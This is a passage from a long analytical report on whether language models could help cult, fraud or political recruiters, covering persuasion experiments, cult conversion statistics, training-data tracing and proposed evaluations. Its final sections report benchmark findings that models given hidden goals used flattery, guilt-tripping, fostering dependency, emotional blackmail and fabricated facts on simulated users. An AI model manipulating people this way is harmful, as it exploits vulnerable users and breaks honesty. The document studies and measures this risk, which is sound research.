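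The experiments also assigned participants at random, so the models could not select their targets, which is the first step in most of the documented methods. Random assignment is the right way to measure an average effect, but a recruiter cares about the few people who respond strongly.

The experiments also could not include a friendship, a first profit or a move into a shared house. Other experiments come closer to the historical methods, including a trial of romance-baiting and one in which Sabour and colleagues gave an agent explicit manipulation strategies.

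A change of opinion about a policy is also a weak guide to whether someone will act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study, by several of the same researchers, in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and conversations dense with information were less effective at producing political action. The donation experiment shows that information about what an action will achieve can move people to act. But participants could give at most £1, which the researchers had given them minutes earlier, and this is a much smaller commitment than joining a group or sending savings to a stranger.

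### From the laboratory to real influence

Some sceptics accept the laboratory results but doubt that they matter much outside the lab. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes this argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), an essay for Transformer, an online publication about AI. He calls being persuasive the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers paid people to sit down and talk to a chatbot, which few campaigns or recruiters can do.

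He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful but modest because a cheap conversation doesn't make people easier to reach.

The follow-up results support him. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again, in most cases ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than other participants. The 2025 experiments found more persistence, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month, but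 campaigns last longer than that, and cults last longer still.

One reply to Simon's point about attention is that hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and nobody has to pay them to start. This applies to a company that runs a popular chatbot, or to anyone who can influence what it says, but not to an outsider who has to get a stranger to answer a message. Hackenburg and colleagues do cite reports that outsiders such as political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

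A second reply is that some persuaders need to convince far fewer people than a campaign does. Simon's cost figures are about voters, and a campaign has to move thousands of them to change a result, while a swindler or a cult needs only a few successes. Simon lists cults and scams among the things people fear from persuasive AI, but he distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments he relies on mostly tried to measure persuasion, so they are weaker evidence about fraud that depends on deceit.

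The decay of the effects may mean that AI persuasion is weak, or that one conversation is not enough. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Documented recruitment methods rarely relied on a single meeting. An experiment could bring people back for many conversations, using information with one group and a staged method with another. This would test the information view under the conditions where the historical methods are supposed to be strongest.

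## The case that the historical methods worked less well than their reputation

The experiments on political persuasion used short, simplified versions of the old methods, so they don't show whether the originals were powerful. Sceptics about the historical record doubt that they were. Most people who met a cult's recruiters never joined, most of those who joined soon left, and much of the methods' reputation comes from the few who stayed. If the sceptics are right, even a model that had mastered every playbook would give its user little uplift.

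The reputation is easy to document. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey of 383 people in Nevada, in which 78% believed in brainwashing and 30% thought that nobody would join a religious cult without it. People can also form such opinions on very little evidence. The British sociologist Eileen Barker reports in *Religious Movements* (1986) that a survey in January 1979, two months after the deaths at Jonestown, asked residents of Washington, DC about a list of religious movements that included an invented one. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

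### How many people joined and stayed

Barker produced the most useful figures on how well one group's methods worked. In the 1970s a member of the Unification Church, the movement that Lofland and Stark had observed, offered her access to it. Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that about two years passed before she could start on her own terms. These included independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also collected questionnaires. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. Barker's book on the study, *The Making of a Moonie*, appeared in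 1984.

Its central test used the church's residential weekend workshops. The church controlled the environment almost completely, Barker writes in *In God's Name*. Guests had few chances to talk without a member present, and members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. If the workshops were as irresistible as newspapers suggested, Barker reasoned, everyone who attended should have joined.

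For *The Making of a Moonie*, Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. According to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's 1984 review of the book, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. The share is even smaller when counted from an earlier stage. Of the people who visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years, according to Wikipedia's article on the book.

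Other figures support this. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Richardson notes that The Family, formerly the Children of God, attracted more than 57,000 young people over 25 years but had only about 3,000 adult members at the end. Barker later found that a large majority of the first children raised in the Unification Church had also left it, although it had influenced them from birth.

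These numbers show that the technique was not irresistible, but almost no method of persuasion is. The workshops could have had a low success rate and still have recruited many more people than an ordinary invitation would have. Barker had no similar group who received only an ordinary invitation, so her figures cannot show whether the workshops did better.

Defenders of the mind control theory think 4% is impressive, because those people became full-time members after a single weekend. They compare it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where by their figures about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their families and jobs. But Barker's guests had volunteered for a residential weekend, so they were probably more interested from the start than a crowd at a rally.

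The people who joined were more often middle-class and idealistic than those who did not, and many were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. They did not stand out as weak or suggestible. When Barker asked people what their ideals had been when they met the church, the answer that best distinguished members was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Finding such people may have contributed more to the church's success than anything its members said to them at the workshop.

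The London figures may also understate what the church could do elsewhere, because its operation in northern California had a reputation for more intensive recruiting. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes an anthropologist's three-day stay at a workshop there under an assumed identity. She did not find the brainwashing she expected, but she was struck by how much the members' subtle methods of socialisation influenced her. Deception was also common. According to Sexton, 18% of the American members in Barker's study said they had joined without realising it was Moon's church.

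### Friends and strangers

At least one large movement recruited more people through its members' existing relationships than by approaching strangers. The sociologist David Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement known for approaching passers-by on pavements and in shopping centres. He examined how 330 people had joined between 1966 and 1974 and found that strangers had recruited only 18% of them. Members mostly recruited people from their own families and social circles.

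Snow thought the movement could recruit through friends because it let members keep their outside friendships. A closed group such as the Unification Church had to put more effort into recruiting strangers, which may partly explain its low recruitment rate.

Snow and Phillips tested the Lofland-Stark model on the same movement and found little support for it as a whole. Two of its seven conditions held up, emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them. They argued that conversion to any group is very unlikely without both. A plan from a language model doesn't give a recruiter more friends or relatives.

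### Why the record overstates success

Much of the historical record comes from successful recruiters, former members and prosecutors, who had little reason to count the people who said no. Prosecutors, for example, usually see a fraud only after somebody has lost money.

Former members are also a selected group. Writers who favoured the brainwashing explanation relied heavily on people who had been through "deprogramming", in which someone seized a member and held them until they renounced the group. Barker reports that several researchers found these people described their movements much more harshly than members who had left on their own. Richardson suggests this is because deprogrammers taught their captives that the group had brainwashed them, and a deprogramming succeeded when the captive agreed.

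Committed members also give unreliable accounts of their own conversion. Snow and Phillips examined 504 testimonies from the Buddhist movement's newspaper and found that 69% mentioned an earlier spiritual problem, such as a lack of purpose, and that members recalled about three personal problems each. This is weak evidence that distress makes people easier to convert, because personal problems are also common in the general population. In a 1957 survey of American adults, roughly 41% reported problems in their marriages, 75% had trouble raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Converts also learn a new way of interpreting their past, so they may come to describe ordinary troubles as the reason they needed the group.

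Interviewing only the people who joined can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. A choir holds an open evening for 1,000 visitors. Its members give 900 of them a warm personal welcome, and the other 100 arrive too late for it. Of the 900, 18 (2%) join. A researcher then interviews only the new singers to find out whether the welcome worked.

| | If the welcome has no effect | If it doubles the chance of joining |
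|---|---|---|
| Joined, of 900 who had the welcome | 18 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Joined, of 100 who missed it | 2 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Share of new singers who had the welcome | 90% | 95% |

In both cases nearly every new singer remembers the welcome, and many would probably say it won them over. The researcher could easily conclude from the interviews that it is a powerful method, even though 882 of the 900 people who received it did not join. The researcher cannot tell whether the welcome was useless or doubled recruitment without also talking to the people who went home.

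Many successful frauds also go unrecorded. Maurer's informants believed that nine victims in ten never went to the police. If they were right, court records leave out most of the people who lost money, as well as nearly all of those who refused. The true success rate of the big con could therefore be higher or lower than its reputation suggests.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Sceptics mainly dispute the theory that cults can override a person's will by using affection, guilt and other psychological pressure in place of physical force. Richardson argues that this theory goes well beyond the research cited to support it. Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein studied people many of whom had been imprisoned by the Chinese authorities, and even there the methods mostly changed people's behaviour rather than their beliefs. The samples were small. Lifton gave detailed information on only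 11 of his 40 subjects, and Schein's original work covered 15 American civilians.

Richardson adds that many studies found membership benefited people, reducing their distress and use of illegal drugs. But current members are as selective a sample as deprogrammed former members, because people who were miserable in a group are more likely to have left before researchers studied it.

In May 1987 the American Psychological Association's board for social and ethical responsibility declined to accept a report from the association's task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who testified about brainwashing in court, led the task force. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though critics of brainwashing theory often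 treat its decision as a verdict against the theory.

Hassan conducted a survey on his BITE model partly to supply the numbers the field lacked, because he believes that courts give more weight to quantitative research. But consistent survey answers do not show that the practices took away anyone's ability to choose, which is the point in dispute.

The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne, who founded a network of scholars of new religions, says that Hassan's model provides a "pseudo-scientific rationale" for mistreating minority faiths. He objects that its criteria could describe almost any organised group, and that Hassan has applied it to Latter-day Saints, Trump supporters and opponents of vaccines. These objections are a good reason not to use the checklist to decide which groups are cults, or to grade a language model's recruitment plan by counting the checklist items in it. They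 are weaker evidence that the practices don't work, because a practice can be common in ordinary organisations and still influence people strongly.

Both sides have interests at stake. Hassan works as an expert witness and counsels former members. On the other side, the Unification Church and other movements sponsored academic conferences, and scholars argued publicly over whether to attend. Barker defended going. Her count of who joined and who left is less open to this bias than either side's testimony, because it depends less on how anyone interprets a conversion.

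### Control after recruitment

The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offered a version of the theory that fits the low conversion rates. In a 1998 paper on "exit costs", he argued that control operates after recruitment rather than during it, as a group makes leaving harder until members feel unable to go. Barker's workshop figures don't contradict this, because they mostly measure a stage at which Zablocki expected little control.

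Janja Lalich, another American sociologist, explained why members might stay even when nobody physically stops them. She built on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know. Lalich used the term "bounded choice" for what happens in a closed group, where the beliefs and rules exclude other options and members make choices that look irrational from outside but serve their highest ideals as the group defines them.

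Barker rejects the word "brainwashing", but one of her cases closely matches these accounts. A woman she calls Amy answered an advertisement for yoga classes in her early twenties and later moved in with the group that ran them. She lost touch with her family and friends and came to believe she had nowhere else to go. The group also separated members who became too close, so she had no one to compare doubts with. Later, at a remote training centre in South America, a trainer subjected her to fasting, exhaustion and abuse. She eventually took part in an attempted hijacking. Barker stresses that Amy changed gradually.

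Departures are the hardest evidence for Zablocki to explain. Most of Barker's converts left voluntarily within two years. Zablocki could reply that they left before their exit costs had risen very far. If so, the yearly rate of leaving should fall the longer people stay. But it would also fall if the least committed members left first, so a falling rate would not prove that exit costs were responsible. The children raised in the church are a better test, because leaving must have been hard for many of them when their parents belonged. A large majority left anyway, so exit costs may hold some people very firmly without holding most.

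### What a short test can detect

If control comes late and depends on a group, a short text conversation cannot detect it. A ten-minute test with a stranger resembles a recruiter's first approach in the street, the stage where the historical methods succeeded least often.

Experts scoring written plans could look for steps that would cut people off from outsiders or make leaving harder, but they would be judging from the same biased record. In conversations that last for months, evaluators could measure whether people see less of their friends and how hard they find it to stop.

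### When attempts are cheap

Low success rates matter less to a persuader who can make very many attempts. Suppose that a plain invitation converts 1.8% of people and a method from the historical record converts 2%. A human recruiter who speaks to 500 people a year would gain one extra convert a year by using the method, while software that reaches a million people would gain 2,000. So an advantage too small for a human recruiter to notice could do considerable harm when software uses it at that scale.

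Software would reduce the work of cult recruitment only in the early stages. The Unification Church's 4% came after a weekend workshop in which members hardly left their guests alone, so using software to fill the workshops would also have required more hosts, beds and meals. Online fraud doesn't have this limit, because a swindler can conduct the whole relationship in text, up to the payment.

Automation also helps a persuader who knows nothing about historical methods. If the plain invitation also recruited 2% of the people who received it, the software would recruit just as many people without a playbook, and the danger would come entirely from automation. A test of recombination therefore needs to compare a model's plan with an ordinary invitation sent to similar people, and count everyone who received either one, including those who weren't recruited.

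## Whether models hold this knowledge and can recombine it

To write a recruitment plan that outperforms an ordinary invitation, a model must have learned the historical methods and be able to combine parts of them in ways it has never read. Researchers have developed tools for studying both abilities, but have mostly applied them to other material, such as novels, internet slang and figures of speech.

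### Searching the training data

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders search large open collections of text instead. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) describes a search engine for four such collections, which together contain 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The engine sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side. It counts a phrase by finding the first and last occurrence in that sorted order. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

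A researcher could count the pages that contain the phrase "mystical manipulation", one of Lifton's criteria. The count would include pages that only mention the phrase and miss pages that explain the idea in other words.

A related tool starts from what a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, trace the responses of OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, through all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data. The system works in five steps:

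1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive of these, favouring long stretches with uncommon words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, a tool that searches its training data found the story's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits. If OLMo wrote a recruitment plan, the tool could show which of the plan's phrases also appear in the training data. But the tool's developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output.

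Finding no match is also weak evidence that a plan is original, because rewording hides the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into short fragments that many files shared, and OLMoTrace often no longer ranked the true source first. A plan that paraphrased Maurer throughout could likewise look original.

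### Memorised books

Researchers can also test whether a model has stored a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

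A passage counted as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.1%. A threshold this low can still indicate memorisation, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time. In a novel published after the Llama models' training data ended, no passage came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

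Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and could reproduce nearly all of it from the opening words. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across Books3, so its average is a poor estimate for any one book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) studies the same problem in commercial models.

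Judging by their titles, none of the 200 books is a manual or study of recruitment by cults, swindlers or political movements. The only one with "cult" in its title, *The Cult of Loving Kindness*, is a science-fiction novel. These experiments therefore don't show whether any model has memorised Maurer or Lifton. An author's name is also a poor guide to whether a book describes recruitment. Books3 contains 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, according to an analysis reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but reading them would not teach anyone how Scientology recruits.

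Large models have still very likely learned the main playbooks. Meta also trained Llama 3 on books from LibGen, a pirate library that holds more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers, and a library of that size probably includes much of the scholarship on cults and fraud. Models could also learn the best-known ideas without the books. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4 could reproduce famous quotations that many websites repeat, although its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Many websites also summarise Lifton's eight criteria, so a model could learn them the same way. All of this is inference from the general contents of the collections.

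A model can understand the big con without knowing Maurer's exact words, so testing what it knows about a book would be more relevant than testing whether it has memorised passages. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) compared how GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini performed on books inside and outside Books3. Evaluators could make the same comparison with books about confidence tricks, and ask the models what each step of a trick is for.

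### What models know about extremist groups

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3 directly about groups that recruit, namely the Wagner Group of Russian mercenaries, the QAnon conspiracy movement and a neo-Nazi organisation. They judged its answers generally correct. After they gave it three sample answers written from a QAnon believer's point of view, it answered further questions as a believer too. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training before it could imitate extremist manifestos.

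McGuffie and Newhouse compared GPT-3's output with four features of online radicalisation, such as content that builds a strong group identity. They did not show the output to readers, and they recommended a survey to find out how believable and effective it was. Their factual questions were about names, places and beliefs. GPT-3 could also imitate a forum post inviting people to join a group, but a single post is much simpler than a staged method.

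De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *IYKYK*. They collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront, whose members use slang that outsiders find hard to follow. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups reviewed 3,050 candidate words from each forum and identified 1,401 in-group terms from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

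The researchers then asked seven models to recognise the terms, and had one of the best, Llama 3.3 70B, define them. They gave it four levels of help:

- an explanation of what in-group language is, and the word;
- full instructions, including the forum's name and ideology;
- the instructions and one post that used the word;
- the instructions and ten posts.

The model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly with the least help and 90.3% with ten posts. For Stormfront, it reached 73.5% with ten posts. The researchers think it did worse there because members rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meanings are hard to work out from context.

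Only the 44.7% from the shortest prompt comes close to measuring retrieval, because with ten posts the model was partly working out meanings as it read. Even 44.7% may be too low, since the shortest prompt did not name the forum and the model refused a few requests. Models probably know more about playbooks than about forum slang. Slang changes quickly, and developers often filter toxic posts out of training data, whereas Maurer and Lifton wrote respectable books that have been in print for decades.

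Because models improve with context, gaps in a model's training may not prevent misuse. A person who owns a copy of *The Big Con* can paste a chapter into the conversation, and the model then only needs to adapt the method or combine it with others, not retrieve it from its training.

### Combining skills at random

Nobody can read everything a model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether the model has combined ideas for itself. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Skill-Mix* by counting combinations. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each task they drew a few skills and one topic at random, and asked a model for a short text about the topic that used every skill. A task with three skills allowed only two sentences.

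GPT-4 graded the results. A text earned one point for each skill it used, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. In a stricter version, the researchers removed 17 common skills and gave no credit for any skill that the text mentioned by name. The table shows the share of tasks on which the best of a model's three attempts earned full marks.

| Skills combined | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, stricter version |
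|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

To judge whether these successes were new, Yu and colleagues estimated how often each combination would turn up in training data by chance. They put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of sentences, the average frequency of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the size of the collection at no more than 50 billion sentences. For a given set of five skills and a topic, the expected number of examples is then at most

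0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So the training data could contain examples for at most about 7% of the five-skill tasks. GPT-4 succeeded at 12% of them in the stricter version. Even if it had copied an answer wherever one existed, the other five percentage points, about 40% of its successes, would have to be new combinations. With six skills, the training data could cover only about 0.1% of the tasks, and GPT-4 succeeded at 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been new combinations.

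The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. They also used RedPajama, an open dataset, in place of GPT-4's unpublished training data. But the result for six skills would hold even if the estimate were off by a wide margin.

Later work suggests that combining skills is partly a general ability that models can learn. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on texts that combined one to three skills, then tested them on combining up to five. The models improved at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning. Training a model to combine harmless skills may therefore also make it better at combining harmful ones, though the experiment did not test this.

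GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models can almost certainly combine more skills than it could. It is less clear how far this ability extends to recruitment. A model can use a metaphor and a red herring in the same sentence, but a recruitment plan has to put its techniques in a workable order, which Skill-Mix does not test.

### Fifteen tactics in twenty settings

The same method could produce a test of recombination. Suppose evaluators start with 15 tactics, the number listed in PersuSafety, a benchmark of unethical persuasion. The number of ways to choose three of them is

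(15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 455.

With 20 settings, such as a gym, a night class or an investment forum, there are 455 × 20 = 9,100 possible tasks. Evaluators could draw a hundred at random, as Yu and colleagues did, and draw a new hundred for the next model.

9,100 tasks are not enough to guarantee that a model's answers are new. Skill-Mix's estimate only works for five or more skills. With three skills, the same frequencies allow for as many as 330 examples of each combination in the training data.

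Recruitment tactics are probably rarer than metaphors, but they tend to appear together. Suppose one passage in 1,000 illustrates a given tactic, and one in 10,000 concerns a given setting. If the tactics occurred independently, a collection of 50 billion passages would contain an average of 0.005 examples of each task, and nearly every good answer would be new. But a writer who describes one tactic often describes others, and Hassan's checklist has 50 entries in one place. If a passage that illustrates one tactic has a 10% chance of illustrating each of the others, the average rises to 50.

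Evaluators could reduce this problem by combining tactics from different families, such as union organising and confidence tricks, which fewer writers discuss together. They could also check for overlap with the infini-gram engine, which can find documents that contain several phrases at once. Using more tactics per task would help too, but five tactics drawn at random may not fit into any sensible plan. Yu and colleagues left out skills that were hard to combine, but a test of recombination might keep some conflicting sets and credit a model that points out the conflict.

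Skill-Mix also gives the model a definition and an example of every skill, so it does not test retrieval. Evaluators could run each task twice, once with definitions of the tactics and once with only their names. A model that did well only with the definitions could recombine tactics but not retrieve them.

### A safer version of the test

Evaluators could ask the model to recognise combined methods in case histories, which would avoid collecting thousands of harmful plans. One case might describe an investment club that befriends lonely retirees, pays them a small early profit and tells them not to discuss the club with relatives. A good answer would identify the early profit as a method used in confidence tricks and the pressure to shut out relatives as one used by cults, and explain how each makes the other more effective. Evaluators could also ask the model to design a course that teaches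 bank staff to notice such combinations.

Both tasks would be useful in themselves, and a model would have little reason to refuse them. But recognising a combination is usually easier than inventing one. Similarly, Yu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 seemed better at grading the texts than at writing them. A high score on the case histories might therefore overstate a model's ability to devise a plan. A low score would be more reassuring, provided the model had really tried.

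The prevention course would test whether the model understands how methods fit together, but not whether it could choose a method for a particular person or adapt when that person became suspicious. Banks and police forces also publish a lot of advice about scams, so a model could write a decent course largely from memory.

Asking for a choir recruitment plan instead would test whether the model can build a plan, but only from methods a choir could ethically use. A model that is good at friendly invitations might be poor at coercion, or the reverse.

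### Keeping the test secret and scoring it

Once a test is public, later models may train on it. Yu and colleagues proposed releasing only a tenth of the skills and topics in a Skill-Mix test, partly because early results suggested that fine-tuning on sample answers could raise a model's score. A small test is harder to keep secret. If a test has 20 settings, someone who sees random tasks will need about 72, on average, to see every setting.

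Published case histories have the same weakness, because a model may have read both the case and an expert's analysis of it. Evaluators could write fictional cases, or use real ones that became public after the model's training ended, much as Cooper and colleagues used books from 2025 to check their method.

Scoring would probably be the hardest part. When five language technology researchers graded Skill-Mix answers, their grades differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades. Models are cheaper graders, but they can be more generous to models from their own family. On three-skill tasks, GPT-4 never gave full marks to Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, while Llama-2-70B gave full marks to Llama-2-7B on 33% of the tasks and to Mistral-7B on 17%.

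Experts agree more when the question is narrow. In the pilot for the slang study, one of the researchers and the expert annotators judged whether 50 words from each forum were in-group terms. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests replacing a plan's overall grade with several smaller questions: which documented methods it uses, whether their order makes sense, whether any of them conflict, and whether a known source already combines these methods. The last question is the hardest, because few scholars know the literature on cults, fraud and political organising equally well.

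### Describing a method and carrying it out

Models sometimes name a technique without using it. In Skill-Mix, a text could earn credit for metaphor just by mentioning the word. When Yu and colleagues stopped giving credit for this, without removing any skills, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 20% to 10% on three-skill tasks and from 8% to 1% on four-skill tasks. GPT-4's scores fell much less. The slang study shows a similar gap between recognising a term and understanding it. Many incel terms end in "-cel", which makes them easy to spot, but the model sometimes linked the ending to excelling.

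The same weakness can be hard to see in a recruitment plan. The plan might begin with "build trust over several weeks", which is good advice but leaves out how to do it. That may be enough for an experienced swindler, but a beginner would need to know what to do when the other person stops replying.

Evaluators could test for this by letting the model write a plan for the choir, then reporting that the first visitors enjoyed the rehearsal but did not return, and asking what to do next. A model that understood its plan should be able to say which stage had probably failed and change the later stages to fit.

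## What benchmarks and red teams have found

A model that can write a good recruitment plan might never use such methods when it talks to someone. Since 2025, several research groups have asked models to persuade a target and recorded the models' tactics. The target is usually another language model playing a person, so these tests mainly measure a model's propensity to use such tactics and cannot show how many real people would give in.

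### Cult tactics in PersuSafety

The benchmark closest to the historical record is PersuSafety, from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its taxonomy of 15 unethical strategies builds on Pratkanis's mock advice to sellers of pseudoscience. The researchers define one of them, "Exploitative Cult Tactics", as overwhelming affection followed by isolation, control of information, sleep deprivation and emotional manipulation.

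The benchmark has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o1 model drafted persuasion tasks, and human reviewers discarded the implausible ones. This left 472 tasks with harmful goals and 100 with ethically neutral goals.
2. The model under test tried to persuade GPT-4o, which played the target, in up to 15 turns of one or two sentences each. Only the persuader knew the true facts, such as that an investment's projected returns were inflated.
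3. Human annotators checked whether the model had refused the task. If it had not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation for each strategy, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, all now several generations old. Mistral-7B accepted most of the harmful tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them. Models that accepted the tasks relied mainly on deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals. They used cult tactics and information overload least.

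The design of the test probably explains much of this. Its harmful tasks cover relationships, marketing, careers, finance, digital privacy and health, but not recruitment into a group. Someone trying to get a signature on an investment plan has little need for a cult's methods, and 15 short turns are too few to use them. PersuSafety also counts social isolation, creating dependency and playing on identity as separate strategies, so a model could use several parts of a cult's method and still get a low score for cult tactics.

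Overwhelming information was rare for a similar reason. The prompt limited the persuader to a sentence or two per turn, whereas the AI in Hackenburg's experiments wrote nearly 300 words per reply. Neither low score is good evidence that models avoid or cannot use these methods.

### Models that refuse, then manipulate

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most harmful tasks, but it used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to avoid unethical strategies in the tasks it accepts.

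The comparison is flawed because the researchers scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score comes from a smaller and probably unusual set. Claude also judged the conversations, including its own. Selection is less of a concern on the neutral tasks, which models had little reason to refuse. Even on those tasks, with no information about the target's weaknesses, Claude scored 1.29 out of 2 for manipulative emotional appeals, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B.

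Liu and colleagues then gave the targets five personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious and resilient. When the persuader could see the target's vulnerabilities, it made more use of unethical strategies. On neutral tasks, Claude's score for emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. GPT-4o varied its tactics with the target's personality, scoring 1.80 for emotional appeals with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones.

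The model adapted to its target, but the prompt that described the target's weaknesses also told the model to use them when choosing its strategy, so some of the increase comes from following instructions. The result is weaker evidence of what a chatbot would do if it noticed on its own that a user was lonely.

The prompt also listed and defined the strategies, so PersuSafety tests whether a model will apply tactics it has been given, not whether it can retrieve them from training. The model could mix strategies, but the judge scored each one separately and did not assess whether they worked together as a plan.

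### Dependency and emotional blackmail in CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It put each of 13 models through 1,000 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for emotional support or for advice on a purchase, a life decision, a social controversy or an unclear rule. The model receives a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, but no list of tactics, so it has to choose its own. CogManip is broader than ChatbotManip, an earlier dataset by Contro and colleagues that covers eight manipulation strategies in four everyday settings.

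CogManip's 15 strategies come mostly from research on deception, flattery and gaslighting by AI, not from accounts of cults or fraud, but two resemble methods in the historical record. "Dependency" means drawing out the interaction or implying that the user can rely only on the AI. "Emotional blackmail" means using fear, anger or coldness to make someone give in.

GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each strategy. The highest average scores, above 3, were for excessive flattery and empathy and for two ways of hiding the model's aims. Dependency averaged between 2 and 3, and emotional blackmail averaged less than 1. No model flatly denied something the user remembered.

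Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest totals, all above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 was one of the most capable models in the test but scored clearly lower, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

GPT-4o also rated the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept an independent judgement, from 0 (complete surrender) to 1. Yue and colleagues compared resistance with the strategy scores, using each model's average in each type of scenario. Resistance fell most consistently as emotional blackmail scores rose (a correlation of −0.81), followed by dependency (−0.73). But the largest drops in resistance per point were associated with faked authority, false concessions or promises, and fabricated facts, at least 0.1 for each, compared with 0.06 for emotional blackmail and 0.03 for dependency.

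These correlations are weak evidence about people. One model judged both how manipulative the assistant was and how far the user had given in, in a single reading, so its judgment of one could easily have influenced its judgment of the other. The researchers also built part of the effect into the test, because their prompt for the simulated user said it had a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses.

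In a further experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering the user or increasing the user's dependence. Its dependency score rose by 0.70 and its emotional blackmail score by 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. For GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction changed the user's resistance much.

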